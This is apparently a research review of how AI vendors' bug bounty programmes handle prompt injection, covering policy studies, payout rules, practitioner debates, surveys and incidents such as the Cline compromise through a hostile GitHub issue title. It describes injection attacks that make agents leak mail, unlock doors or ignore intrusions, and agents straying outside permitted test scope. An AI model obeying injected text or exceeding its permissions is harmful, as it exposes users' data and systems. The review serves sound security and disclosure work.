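Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups. One group, which they called proactive, contained 46 vendors that told researchers how to report AI issues. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, explained in some detail what they wanted. Another 29 mostly added AI products or types of attack to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed AI reports to a separate form or address and offered no reward for them.

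The largest group, 115 vendors, accepted reports but had no written rules about AI. Cursor was one of them, yet it had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. A vendor with no written rule may still act on a report, but before doing the work, a researcher can't know whether it will.

The study labels the last 103 vendors "restrictive", but only seven of them, including the travel site Tripadvisor, explicitly refused reports about their AI systems. The researchers could not find a reporting channel for the other 96.

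Piao and colleagues report that prompt injection was in scope in 71% of policies, counting only the policies that mentioned it by name. Of those 14 mentions, ten accepted prompt injection and four excluded it. Ten vendors would be less than 4% of the sample. Jailbreaks were in scope in three of 11 mentions. With so few mentions, a policy change at two or three companies would noticeably alter either percentage.

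Vendors agreed much more about the results of attacks than about the technique. They accepted reports of unauthorised access to data in all nine mentions, and reports of actions beyond a user's permissions in all eight. A stranger's email that makes an agent leak a mailbox is both a prompt injection and unauthorised access to data, so a company can exclude "prompt injection" from its programme and still pay for that attack.

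The study dates Asana's acceptance of prompt injection to 2020, which is probably wrong because Willison proposed the name two years later. The researchers also couldn't see the rules of private programmes. The largest companies have changed their terms since the data ended. OpenAI, which the study lists as offering no reward for AI issues, now pays for some prompt injections.

### Why vendors turn reports away

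Piao and colleagues also collected vendors' reasons for excluding AI reports of all kinds. Eight vendors wanted a demonstrated effect on security. Seven excluded behaviour they expected from a model. One of these, the travel search company Skyscanner, described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five objected that an attack did not work reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem.

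The requirement to demonstrate an effect is the easiest to defend, because a researcher can meet it by showing what an attacker would gain. Rejecting a report because the model behaved as expected is harder to justify when the product is an agent, since a model that follows instructions in its context is behaving as its makers expect even when an attacker wrote those instructions.

OpenAI argued in its older policy that model security issues were "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This is a fair description of the model, and David C of the NCSC would largely agree with it. But a vendor that can't fix the model can often still change what the agent can access.

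The phrase in the study's title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features". Google used it to explain why it had a separate reward programme for such risks, although out of context it sounds like an excuse for doing nothing. In Google's view, a security flaw needs a fix, but a feature that people can abuse may need to stay in the product with protections against large-scale abuse.

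### The rules of five programmes

The large programmes' current rules are more alike than their wording suggests. OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for risks that might not qualify for its older security programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the terms of the AI programme Google launched in October 2025. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of Copilot, and Anthropic runs its programme on HackerOne under a policy dated 7 May 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, pays for flaws in other companies' agents through 0DIN, whose *Program Scope* lists the products and prices.

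| Programme | When a prompt injection can qualify | What the programme does not pay for | Highest listed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | A third party's text makes a victim's agent do harm or leak sensitive data, at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks, and content rule bypasses with no demonstrated impact | $7,500 at launch |
| Google, AI programme | The attack changes a victim's account or data, or leaks sensitive data without approval | Prompt injections and jailbreaks that are only content problems | $20,000 before bonuses |
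| Microsoft, Copilot | The attack affects the security of someone other than the attacker and is at least moderately severe | Leaked system prompts, made-up code execution, content problems | $30,000 |
| Anthropic | Not stated; the researcher must show a working attack on its infrastructure or code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Not in the policy |
| Mozilla, 0DIN | The attacker can read data, change data or run commands through a listed product | Under its agent rules, attacks that change only the model's output | $15,000 |

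Google pays for a prompt injection that gets at something valuable, but not for one whose only effect is a bad answer. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two that qualify. In one, injected text makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, it makes an agent summarise someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. Google's rules have caused some confusion. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections were out of scope, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google managers as admitting that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear" before.

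Suppose a stranger's email made an AI assistant add a lunch invitation to the user's calendar, and a researcher reported it. Mozilla would probably count this as an unauthorised change to data, worth at least $2,500 in a listed product. Google also pays for changes to a victim's data. OpenAI might not pay, because the invitation does little harm, and Microsoft doesn't pay for low-severity flaws. If the email instead made the assistant forward a message from the user's bank, the researcher would have a strong case for payment from all four.

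Anthropic's decisions are harder to predict because its policy covers "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code" but excludes "issues related to model content and responses", and a hijacked agent may involve both. The policy does not mention prompt injection by name, but under it, flaws in Anthropic's GitHub automation count as less important unless they affect a core product or system.

Anthropic also pays $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. Guan received the same amount before this version of the policy. The rule gives researchers little reason to look for problems that a vendor will document but not fix, even though customers have to protect themselves against those problems.

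Researchers can receive nothing for reporting a known weakness. Microsoft excludes types of flaw for which it is already working on a broad solution. Anthropic warned in May that it would probably close many reports about bypassing Claude Code's approval requests as duplicates, because it was preparing a general fix. Companies have good reason not to pay for the same information twice, but a general fix can take months, and meanwhile researchers have less incentive to report new ways to exploit the weakness.

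Microsoft also tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. This makes sense because Microsoft can't retrain a model it didn't build. But a hijacking usually involves both the model and the product around it, so Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward such reports or tell researchers which model they use and where to report its flaws.

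### What the payments suggest

Of the programmes in the Edinburgh study, 33 published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for other flaws, nine generally paid more for AI flaws and four paid less. None paid more for AI flaws than for the most severe conventional flaws.

OpenAI's maximum payment is much lower for safety reports than for security flaws. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reported that the safety programme pays up to $7,500, with the maximum requiring a severe, consistently reproducible problem and clear suggestions for fixing it. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OpenAI raised its top security payment to that amount in November, for exceptional critical findings. OpenAI may move a report between the two programmes, so an injection that exposes a serious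 conventional flaw could earn more than $7,500.

AI labs take some jailbreaks seriously enough to run separate bounties for them, even though their general programmes exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that made the model answer five dangerous questions about biology. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only programme for attacks on the company's safeguards. Both companies wanted selected researchers to look for a narrow kind of jailbreak, and did not want thousands of reports about rude chatbot replies. OpenAI also required participants to keep their findings confidential, so the public learns little from its programme.

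A researcher who is paid for hijacking an agent may still not get a CVE. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its CVE policy that it would "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues", which would cover most flaws in ChatGPT's agent. It reserves CVEs mainly for software it distributes, especially when users have to act. This distinction is practical, but it fits poorly with the CVE Program's rule that assigners may not reject a case solely because the product runs in the cloud. Microsoft, by contrast, assigned a CVE to EchoLeak.

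### An attack that works 8% of the time

OpenAI requires that an injection be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". It does not state how many times its staff try each attack. If they try it ten times and require at least five successes, an email that hijacks an agent 8% of the time would almost certainly fail the test.

If the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes in ten is C(10, *k*) × 0.08^*k* × 0.92^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which attempts succeed. Adding the results for five to ten successes gives about 0.06%, or one chance in 1,700, so the researcher will almost certainly not be paid. If 10,000 agents each read the email once, it would hijack about 800 of them. An attack that worked 60% of the time would qualify, even if it reached only 1,000 agents and hijacked about 600.

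The ten-attempt check is also unreliable for attacks close to the limit. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would fail it in 38% of cases. The deceptive email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 worked in half of the tests, so it would have faced the same risk of failing.

In *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, Pan objects to such limits, using the same 8% rate as an example. Pan calculates that an agent making a million tool calls a day would make 80,000 unauthorised transfers, but this assumes that every call encounters the attack, which is far too pessimistic. Pan more convincingly proposes that researchers report how often an attack worked in at least 20 attempts, along with the model version, the agent's tools and a record of at least one success. The company would then pay more for attacks that work more often.

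There is still a good case for OpenAI's threshold, since it lets staff quickly dismiss a lucky result. They need to do this because invalid reports written with AI have become a serious burden. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that this burden had led Google to stop accepting product reports in its open-source bounty programme. Ticong (2026) reported in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* that Apple had limited how many reports a researcher can have open. Hale (2026) described in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* how GitHub split its programme into a public and a private part. The AI-written reports were not specifically about prompt injection, but the same kind of staff have to sort through prompt injection reports too.

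Fixes for unreliable attacks are also harder to verify. An engineer tests a fix by repeating the attack. If the attack used to work half the time, an unimproved agent would have only a 3% chance of resisting five attempts in a row, so five failures are decent evidence of progress. If it used to work 8% of the time, the engineer needs 36 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. This matters less to OpenAI than to a small vendor, because OpenAI already runs automated attacks on its agents and could repeat a reported one hundreds of times.

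The threshold also encourages researchers to understand an attack well enough to make it reliable, which helps whoever has to fix it. But a researcher whose attack works 8% of the time must either make it more reliable, and so more dangerous, before reporting it or expect no money. OpenAI may still investigate and fix problems it doesn't pay for. However, the rule applies the same threshold to an email that spoils a summary and one that empties a mailbox. A lower threshold for attacks with severe consequences would keep most of the benefit, because staff could still quickly reject unreliable attacks that do little harm.

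### Thacker and Miessler on what counts as the bug

Practitioners disagree among themselves about what these programmes should be paying for. Joseph Thacker, who looks for flaws in return for bounties, used to treat prompt injection as a vulnerability in its own right. Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, explains why he changed his mind. He now thinks that in about 95% of cases, injection is only the way an attack is delivered, and the vulnerability is what the application lets the model do next. (The 95% is his impression, not a measurement.)

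He illustrates this with an application that answers questions about a user's email. A stranger's message could make it leak a summary by loading an image from the attacker's server, sending an email or visiting a web address. The injection is much the same each time, but the fixes differ, and none of them depends on the model recognising the attack. The developer could restrict where images load from, require approval before any email is sent, and stop the model from visiting web addresses it has written itself.

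Thacker, who has a financial interest in the matter, complains that companies treat several reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, even when each needs a different fix. Under Anthropic's rules, for example, several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause earn a single bounty. If the cause is taken to be the model's inability to separate instructions from data, almost all hijackings of the same agent could count as one flaw. Thacker wants researchers to name the specific failure, such as an agent sending email without authorisation, which would also show the developer what to repair.

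His friend Daniel Miessler disagrees. In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025), he compares a language model to the Pope, who has to walk through crowds to do his job. Standing close to thousands of strangers makes the Pope vulnerable, even though he and his guards accept the risk. Likewise, a company may have to accept prompt injection to offer an agent, but it should still count it when judging the system's overall risk. Miessler worries that people who call the weakness inherent will stop looking for designs that avoid it.

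Miessler also argues that since security staff call SQL injection a vulnerability, they should call prompt injection one too, even though it is harder to fix. He reports that Sam Altman told him in 2025 that a solution would probably need a fundamental advance in computer science.

Part of the dispute comes from using one word for both a general type of weakness and a specific flaw. The official category that Miessler cites for SQL injection describes a general type, as does the category for prompt injection in the same system, whereas a CVE covers one specific flaw. Miessler is right that the general weakness belongs in any assessment of an agent's risks, but a developer also needs to know which specific flaw to fix, as Thacker argues. Miessler more or less accepts this division, agreeing in a note that bounty programmes should require a demonstrated attack and impact because they exist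 to find particular problems.

Thacker and Miessler differ most clearly when an injection reaches nothing of value, such as when a researcher gets a chatbot to reveal its system prompt. Thacker's view depends on what the prompt contains. If the developer put a password in it, that was the flaw, and otherwise there may be nothing to fix. Miessler could still treat the leak as evidence that the model will disobey its developer. Microsoft generally doesn't pay for such leaks, and Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its consumer apps, so the text itself is often not secret.

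Microsoft explicitly excludes injections that affect only the attacker's own session. The attacker has hijacked an agent that was already working for them, and no one else is harmed. But the same text might also work if it arrived in someone else's email, which would make the attack more serious. A researcher can often test this by setting up a second account as the victim, and it seems reasonable to ask for that step.

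When an attacker steals another user's data, Thacker and Miessler would both call the result a vulnerability, and most programmes would pay a bounty. Thacker would focus on closing the route by which the data left. That helps immediately, but another route may remain, as Guan warned Anthropic. Miessler would emphasise keeping the model's susceptibility on the list of open risks after the repair, which is also wise but gives the developer no immediate fix.

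Thacker allows for exceptions in the remaining 5% of cases. For example, a company might use a model to read security logs and flag attacks. An intruder who can write text into the logs might cause the model to ignore the intrusion. This can do harm even if the model has no email or web access, because the company relies on its judgement. A human could check every log entry, but then the company would have no use for the model. Thacker accepts that prompt injection is itself the vulnerability here, and that developers can only reduce the risk and accept what remains. Programmes that require evidence of stolen data or an unauthorised action could easily overlook such failures.

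### The Eurostar chatbot

Researchers sometimes overstate what they have found. On 22 December 2025, the security company Pen Test Partners published a report on the train operator Eurostar's public chatbot and called its findings an "AI vulnerability" in the title. In reply, mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language models, said that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities.

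The report described four problems. The chatbot's filter checked only the user's latest message, so a user could get around it by altering earlier ones. The researchers also extracted the system prompt. The chatbot displayed web code without cleaning it first, which let users run code in their own browsers. The server accepted made-up conversation IDs, which might have let one customer interfere with another's chat if other protections were missing.

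mldangelo objected that the researchers had not shown any harm to another person. The chatbot had no tools or privileged access, so someone who bypassed its filter could only make it write different text. He considered the display of web code a real but minor bug, and agreed that Eurostar should follow the report's advice on all four points. In his view, the findings would have been serious if the researchers had read another customer's chat, changed a booking or run code in a support worker's browser.

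This criticism is mostly fair by the standards of the large bounty programmes. Microsoft would probably not have paid for the system prompt or for an injection that affected only the person who typed it. The report itself said "these issues weren't desperately serious" and was concerned mainly with what might happen if Eurostar gave the chatbot more abilities. That is a sensible warning for a client before an upgrade, but the headline suggested a more immediate danger.

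The criticism is less convincing on the conversation numbers. mldangelo notes that testing access to other customers' chats would have been out of scope, so the lack of demonstrated harm doesn't show that those chats were safe. Companies that pay only for proven harm need to give researchers a permitted way to prove it. Microsoft asks researchers to create their own test accounts, and Pan suggests that companies go further by setting up artificial customers whose data researchers may try to steal.

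## Surveys and interviews with security staff

Many security staff tell researchers they worry about prompt injection, but most of them also use AI at work, and some rely heavily on agents. Surveys reach people who don't speak at conferences, so they can show whether other practitioners share the views of the best-known critics. However, security companies paid for many of the surveys, and none of those described here compares staff at AI labs with outside practitioners.

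### What security operations staff raised themselves

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026 and covered 17 organisations, mostly in Europe. The interviewees included analysts, engineers, managers and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. All 25 had already used language models.

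The interviewers asked participants to rate five risks of using AI models in security work: made-up output, bias, declining performance, leaks of sensitive data and over-reliance (trusting the output too much). The interviewers left out prompt injection because they wanted to ask about consequences, not methods of attack, but many participants brought it up anyway. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, but nobody rated prompt injection, so the study can't show which of the two worried people more.

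Participants held different views on prompt injection. One analyst said no reliable defence existed yet. An engineer considered the risk high for models open to the public and lower for private ones, but a red teamer warned that a model on a company's own server was still a target. The red teamers worried most about tools with powerful permissions. One had found a badly configured Copilot that gave access to every employee's salary. That was an ordinary permissions mistake, but a hijacked assistant could have used the same access.

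Over-reliance can also make prompt injection more dangerous. In Thacker's example, a log-reading model is tricked into ignoring an intrusion, and an analyst who no longer checks the logs would miss the intrusion too. One manager said people come to trust a tool until "they skip the review, because it's easier". Claude Code's users similarly came to approve almost every request.

Many participants still wanted to adopt language models because they felt competitors and attackers left them little choice. Almost all thought running a model on their own hardware would largely prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models at work. The study probably attracted people with an unusual interest in AI, so security staff in general may be less keen.

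### Penetration testers use agents but check their work

Penetration testers attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 of them in *Beyond Automation*, and 159 had used language models for this work in the past year. More than half of those 159 relied mainly on general coding agents such as Claude Code.

About 93% of respondents used a language model in at least a quarter of cases when looking for weaknesses and choosing how to attack, but only 44% thought it could do this alone or with limited checking. Even if AI could handle all the technical work, 85% would keep a human involved, most often to control risk and keep the AI within safe limits.

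The sample represents the profession worldwide poorly, because about 96% of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China and 64 of the 167 respondents did not work in security roles. Yu and colleagues also report no results on prompt injection, although someone could plant instructions in the text that a penetration tester's agent reads from the systems it attacks.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 40 testers, matched in pairs by experience. One member of each pair could use Claude Code with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In eight hours, the assisted testers found an average of 15.3 valid weaknesses, compared with 5.6 for the others. But 15 of the 20 assisted testers attacked something outside the permitted scope, compared with two of the 20 who worked without AI. Although nobody had injected instructions into these agents, the result is a reason not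 to rely on a person to supervise an agent, because the testers had relevant experience and were involved throughout.

Other surveys also found heavy use of AI among security staff. The SANS Institute, a training company, surveyed 536 security and IT staff for *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026). The share using AI in their security strategy had risen from 50% to 78% in a year, even though about two-thirds said an AI tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once. A survey by Google Cloud and the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that security teams were their organisations' most enthusiastic AI users, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*.

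Security staff are sceptical about letting AI work unchecked, but most are willing to use it. These attitudes are compatible because a penetration tester, for example, can run an agent on a separate machine that holds nothing valuable and then verify what it finds. Someone who connects an agent to a personal mailbox has neither protection. Still, widespread use suggests that a complete ban on agents would have little support among the people who would have to enforce it.

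### Concern, adoption and controls

Industry surveys often report concern about agents alongside the number of companies that use them and the number that have protected them. These three measures need separating, because a company without agents can worry about them and still have good reason not to buy protection.

For *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI agents, surveyed 164 security and data leaders at large companies in August and September 2025. When asked, "Which AI agent risks worry you the most?", 58% chose prompt injection, second to data leaks at 62%. Only 27% had filters against prompt injection.

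NeuralTrust warns in its survey summary that 72% of organisations "have implemented or are scaling AI agents" but only 29% have comprehensive controls. When it asked what stage they had reached, however, 46% had not started, 40% were running pilots and only 14% had agents in production. Pilots and production together account for only 54%. The gap between adoption and protection is therefore much smaller than NeuralTrust suggests, at least for agents in production.

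VentureBeat asked 100 technical decision-makers whether their organisation had "purchased and implemented dedicated solutions for prompt filtering and abuse detection". It reported that 34.7% said yes and 65.3% said no or couldn't confirm it. (A few presumably skipped the question, since 34.7% can't be a share of exactly 100 people.) The article described the second group as operating without dedicated protections, although some of them didn't know whether they had any. The question also covered only dedicated products that a company had bought, so a company that followed the NCSC's advice and restricted its agents with ordinary software would have to answer no.

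Professional bodies have run larger surveys that say less about prompt injection. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people for its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). Respondents most often cited misinformation (82%) and privacy violations (74%) as AI risks, and prompt injection was not among the five risks ISACA published. ISACA asked about AI in general, and many of its respondents work in auditing or privacy, so this doesn't contradict NeuralTrust's result.

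ISACA's questions about emergencies are a better measure of readiness than a count of filters, because a company needs a way to stop an AI system whatever caused the incident. In the same poll, 56% did not know how long it would take to stop an AI system after a security incident. Only 12% had a documented and regularly tested way to shut down or override AI systems, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*.

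The security company Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 people for the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, and 92% were concerned about AI agents, but the question was so broad that almost everyone gave the same answer. *Security Point Break* (2026) reported a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security staff, in which 81% said that manipulating prompts could expose passwords or similar credentials. Guan had shown that this was possible, so the answer reflects respondents' knowledge more than their worry. The survey's finding on access rules is more informative, as only 22% said their organisation applied them very consistently to agents.

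### Why incident rates range from 15% to 88%

Survey results differ most on how many organisations have had a security incident. Lakera, which sells protection against prompt injection, put the share at 15% in its *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025). In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance published two much higher figures within five days, 47% in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and 65% in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The Paypers' *82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their environments* gives the sponsor and sample for the 65% figure. A survey of financial companies found 20%, according to Business Wire (2026). *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, cites a survey that found 88%.

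| Survey | Run or paid for by | Respondents | What counted as an incident | Share reporting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera | Lakera | 183, June to August 2025 | Security incident with any generative AI, past year | 15% |
| NeuralTrust | NeuralTrust | 164, August and September 2025 | Security incident related to agents, no period given | 19.5% |
| Financial companies, in Business Wire | Anjuna | – | Known AI security incident | 20%, with another 21% unsure |
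| Cloud Security Alliance, 16 April | Zenity | – | Security incident involving an agent, past year | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 21 April | Token Security | 418, January 2026 | Incident related to agents, past year | 65% |
| Survey cited in *aiAuthZ* | – | – | Confirmed or suspected agent incident, past year | 88% |

Companies adopted more agents between these surveys, but that is unlikely to explain the whole range of results. The surveys also define incidents differently. Lakera mentions biased output among its incidents, and the 88% includes incidents that organisations only suspected. *aiAuthZ* nevertheless cites that figure, from a news article, to support its claim that agent failures are "documented in production".

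None of these percentages is a rate of prompt injection. NeuralTrust comes closest, because it asked what kinds of incident had happened, and 68% of the answers included prompt injection. If only the organisations with incidents answered, about 22 of the 164 reported prompt injection. Those incidents may have been minor. About 32 organisations reported an agent incident but only about 23 had agents in production, so some of the incidents probably happened in pilots.

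Respondents can undercount attacks, because they can't report one that nobody noticed, and they may overcount them by blaming an attacker for an agent's own mistake. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study of how organisations should report attacks on agents, found relatively few documented incidents in real operations.

### Sponsors, samples and job titles

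Most sponsors of these surveys sell products meant to address the problem the surveys ask about. NeuralTrust ends its report by recommending an "Agent Firewall", and Bargury's company, Zenity, paid for the survey that found 47%. ISACA, a professional body, also advertised its AI courses and credentials alongside its results, and the SANS report, from a company that sells training, calls for more workforce development. SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Zenity but also Google and Microsoft, which sell AI.

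A survey's sponsor can get a worrying result without falsifying anything, by choosing a broad question, counting "don't know" as unprotected or putting the most alarming number in the headline. NeuralTrust asked respondents to imagine a significant incident and guess its cost, then reported that 40% "estimate financial losses of $1–10 million". Results that don't help the sponsor are more credible, such as NeuralTrust's finding that four in five organisations had had no agent incident.

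The companies also tend to survey people they can easily reach. Lakera recruited through its professional network, mailing lists and players of Gandalf, its online game about tricking a chatbot into revealing a password. Those players probably know more about prompt injection than their colleagues do. Lakera says that its sample is not representative and may lean towards people who care about security.

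Answers also depend on a person's job. In Lakera's survey, developers tended to emphasise misuse, security analysts unauthorised access, researchers new kinds of vulnerability, and business users privacy. These groups were small, but the pattern makes sense, since people notice the problems they deal with. A sample with more developers or managers would therefore produce a different list of top risks.

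In response to an identically worded question in the SANS survey, half of 57 senior security leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley calls this "a real perception difference". It may be, but the two groups did not necessarily work at the same organisations, so both could be describing their employers correctly. With only 57 leaders, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 28 percentage points.

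### A survey that would compare labs with practitioners

No survey appears to have put the same questions about prompt injection to lab staff and outside practitioners. Some SANS respondents worked at technology companies, but the report doesn't show their answers separately. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts, including one from Microsoft's security response team, and combined their views without comparing them. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people in China involved in testing AI for weaknesses, both inside and outside technology companies, but it was about how they organise the work. Existing surveys therefore can't show how far the two sides differ, or even that lab staff worry less.

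Researchers could survey security practitioners and AI companies to measure how much they disagree about prompt injection. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on a different subject, grouped them into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, and examined how various arguments changed their views. A similar survey on prompt injection could include lab staff who build or defend agents, employees of other vendors, security staff at companies that use agents, and independent researchers.

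All respondents should judge the same described product, because "How concerned are you about AI agents?" means different things to different people. The product could be an assistant that reads all of a user's email and can send replies without approval. Respondents would estimate how many of 10,000 users would have private data stolen through prompt injection within a year. They would also say whether the company should release the assistant, and whether it should publish an advisory about a working attack that it can't fully fix. Two people might agree on the number of thefts but disagree about the release, and their answers to a question about concern wouldn't show this.

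Lab staff may also know things that outsiders don't, such as how often their systems detect attacks. After the first round, the researchers could show everyone the same evidence, such as Trajectory Labs' and Rehberger's results for auto mode, and then repeat the questions. If the answers moved closer together, different information probably explained part of the disagreement. If they didn't, the groups more likely disagree about how to interpret the evidence or how much risk to accept.

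The researchers would need a sponsor with nothing to sell in this market. They should invite people from a defined list, such as the speakers and authors at major security and AI conferences, and publish how many replied. Anonymity would matter most for lab staff, who might not want to contradict their employer. SANS reported a gap of 50% against 36%, and the researchers would need about 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one that large. For a gap of 50% against 30%, about 90 in each group would be enough. If too few lab employees agreed to take part, interviews about the same imaginary assistant would be a good substitute, although they would be better for explaining a disagreement than for measuring it.

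## Attacks seen outside the laboratory

Surveys of security staff do not show how much harm prompt injection has done. OpenAI's view that users can decide whether to accept the risk and Gartner's advice to ban AI browsers both depend on assumptions about that harm. Public records contain many examples of hostile text aimed at AI models, but very few cases in which anyone lost money or data as a result.

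Reports on prompt injection often mix up four things: hostile text online, attempts, hijackings and actual losses. Hostile text becomes an attempt only when a working agent reads it. If the agent obeys, the attacker has hijacked it, but the victim may still lose nothing of value, as with the unwanted lunch in the calendar. Nobody can convert one of these counts into another, because a single web page might reach thousands of agents or none.

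### Hostile text on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) gives the best estimate of how common prompt injections are on the web. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They excluded tutorials and articles about the subject from the 27,860 matches, which left 12,075 real injections. These were on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages searched, or about one page in 124,000.

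Website operators wrote about 81% of the injections. Most of the others were in material that sites host for someone else, such as job postings, and only 220 were in comments and similar posts by visitors. In a slightly larger collection of 15,387 injections, which included some from other sources, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose visiting bots, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template was an instruction for the model to return random numbers.

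The researchers also tested whether 13 models would obey such injections while summarising a page. Smaller models that received the page as plain text obeyed in up to 8% of trials. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. At the 8% rate, an agent reading pages at random would obey about one injection per 1.5 million pages, and that injection would probably be harmless.

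Real victims may be much more likely to encounter an attack, since an attacker can email them directly or build a page for something they are likely to search for. The search also relied on familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, so it would have missed the attacks OpenAI described that look like normal office correspondence.

Google reported in April 2026 that malicious injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Its staff searched several Common Crawl snapshots, each containing two to three billion pages, for known phrases. They used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, then reviewed the results by hand. Google did not publish how many malicious injections it found, so the number could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It did not state whether it had adjusted for the varying size of the snapshots.

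Most of what Google found was crude. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and the example Google published was a website author's experiment. Others told AI assistants to delete the files on a user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. It found little sign of the data theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025, although its search left out most social media. Google still expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work. The forecast is plausible, but a three-month rise from an unknown starting point adds little support to it.

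### Attempts against working systems

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reported a much steeper rise. The security company's detections of long malicious payloads increased about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. These figures aren't comparable with Google's because Check Point counted prompts sent to AI systems, while Google counted text on web pages.

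Check Point inferred from the length of the payloads that indirect prompt injection was becoming more important, since hostile text in documents and web pages tends to be longer. But users can also paste in long jailbreaks. The share could also rise if Check Point improved its detector or its customers started giving AI systems longer documents to read. If the detector wrongly flagged just 0.5% of harmless prompts, about half of the detections in May would have been mistakes. Even a correct detection doesn't establish that the attack succeeded.

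Evidence of criminal use is clearer in phishing. In May 2026, Check Point Research described campaigns in which criminals hid text containing prompt injections in their emails to get past AI-powered filters in daily use. Because the target was a filter, a successful injection only delivered a fraudulent email, which a person still had to fall for. The description gives no success rate.

### The attack on Cline

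The best-documented hijacking with real victims involved Cline, a popular AI coding assistant. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool. For eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to their computer. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a report by the security blog grith.ai, reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people were probably affected, because automated systems also download software and some people download it more than once.

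In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity reconstructed the attack with the help of an AI agent. By his account, Cline used Claude to sort the issues that people opened on its GitHub project. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that a hostile issue title could hijack this bot and told Cline on 1 January. He tried three more times to reach the company but got no answer. In late January, somebody else copied the attack from a public project where Khan had been testing it and used it on Cline. Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflow about half an hour later. But the attacker had already stolen a credential for publishing new versions, and it evidently still worked eight days later.

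Prompt injection gave the attacker control of the bot, but the bot could not publish software itself. The attacker reached the publishing credential because the bot shared temporary storage with the workflow that built Cline's nightly releases. If Cline had kept their storage separate, or cancelled the stolen credential in time, the injection would not have led to the February release.

The victims may have lost very little. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the same account had earlier tested a project that another company had set up for bug hunters, so Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a demonstration. If so, the victims avoided serious harm only because the attacker chose not to cause it. Cline's defences would not have kept out malware delivered the same way.

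In its notice, Cline called the incident an "unauthorized npm publication" (npm is the public library people download the tool from) and rated its severity low. Someone counting prompt injections from such notices could easily miss this one.

### LiteLLM and other incidents with different causes

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, the 2026 edition of a report that earlier listed mainly plausible threats, collects CVEs, vendors' advisories and accounts of breaches. Help Net Security's article about it, *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, begins with the attack on LiteLLM, a software package that many agents use to communicate with language models. In March 2026, attackers published backdoored versions of LiteLLM, which received nearly 47,000 downloads in about three hours.

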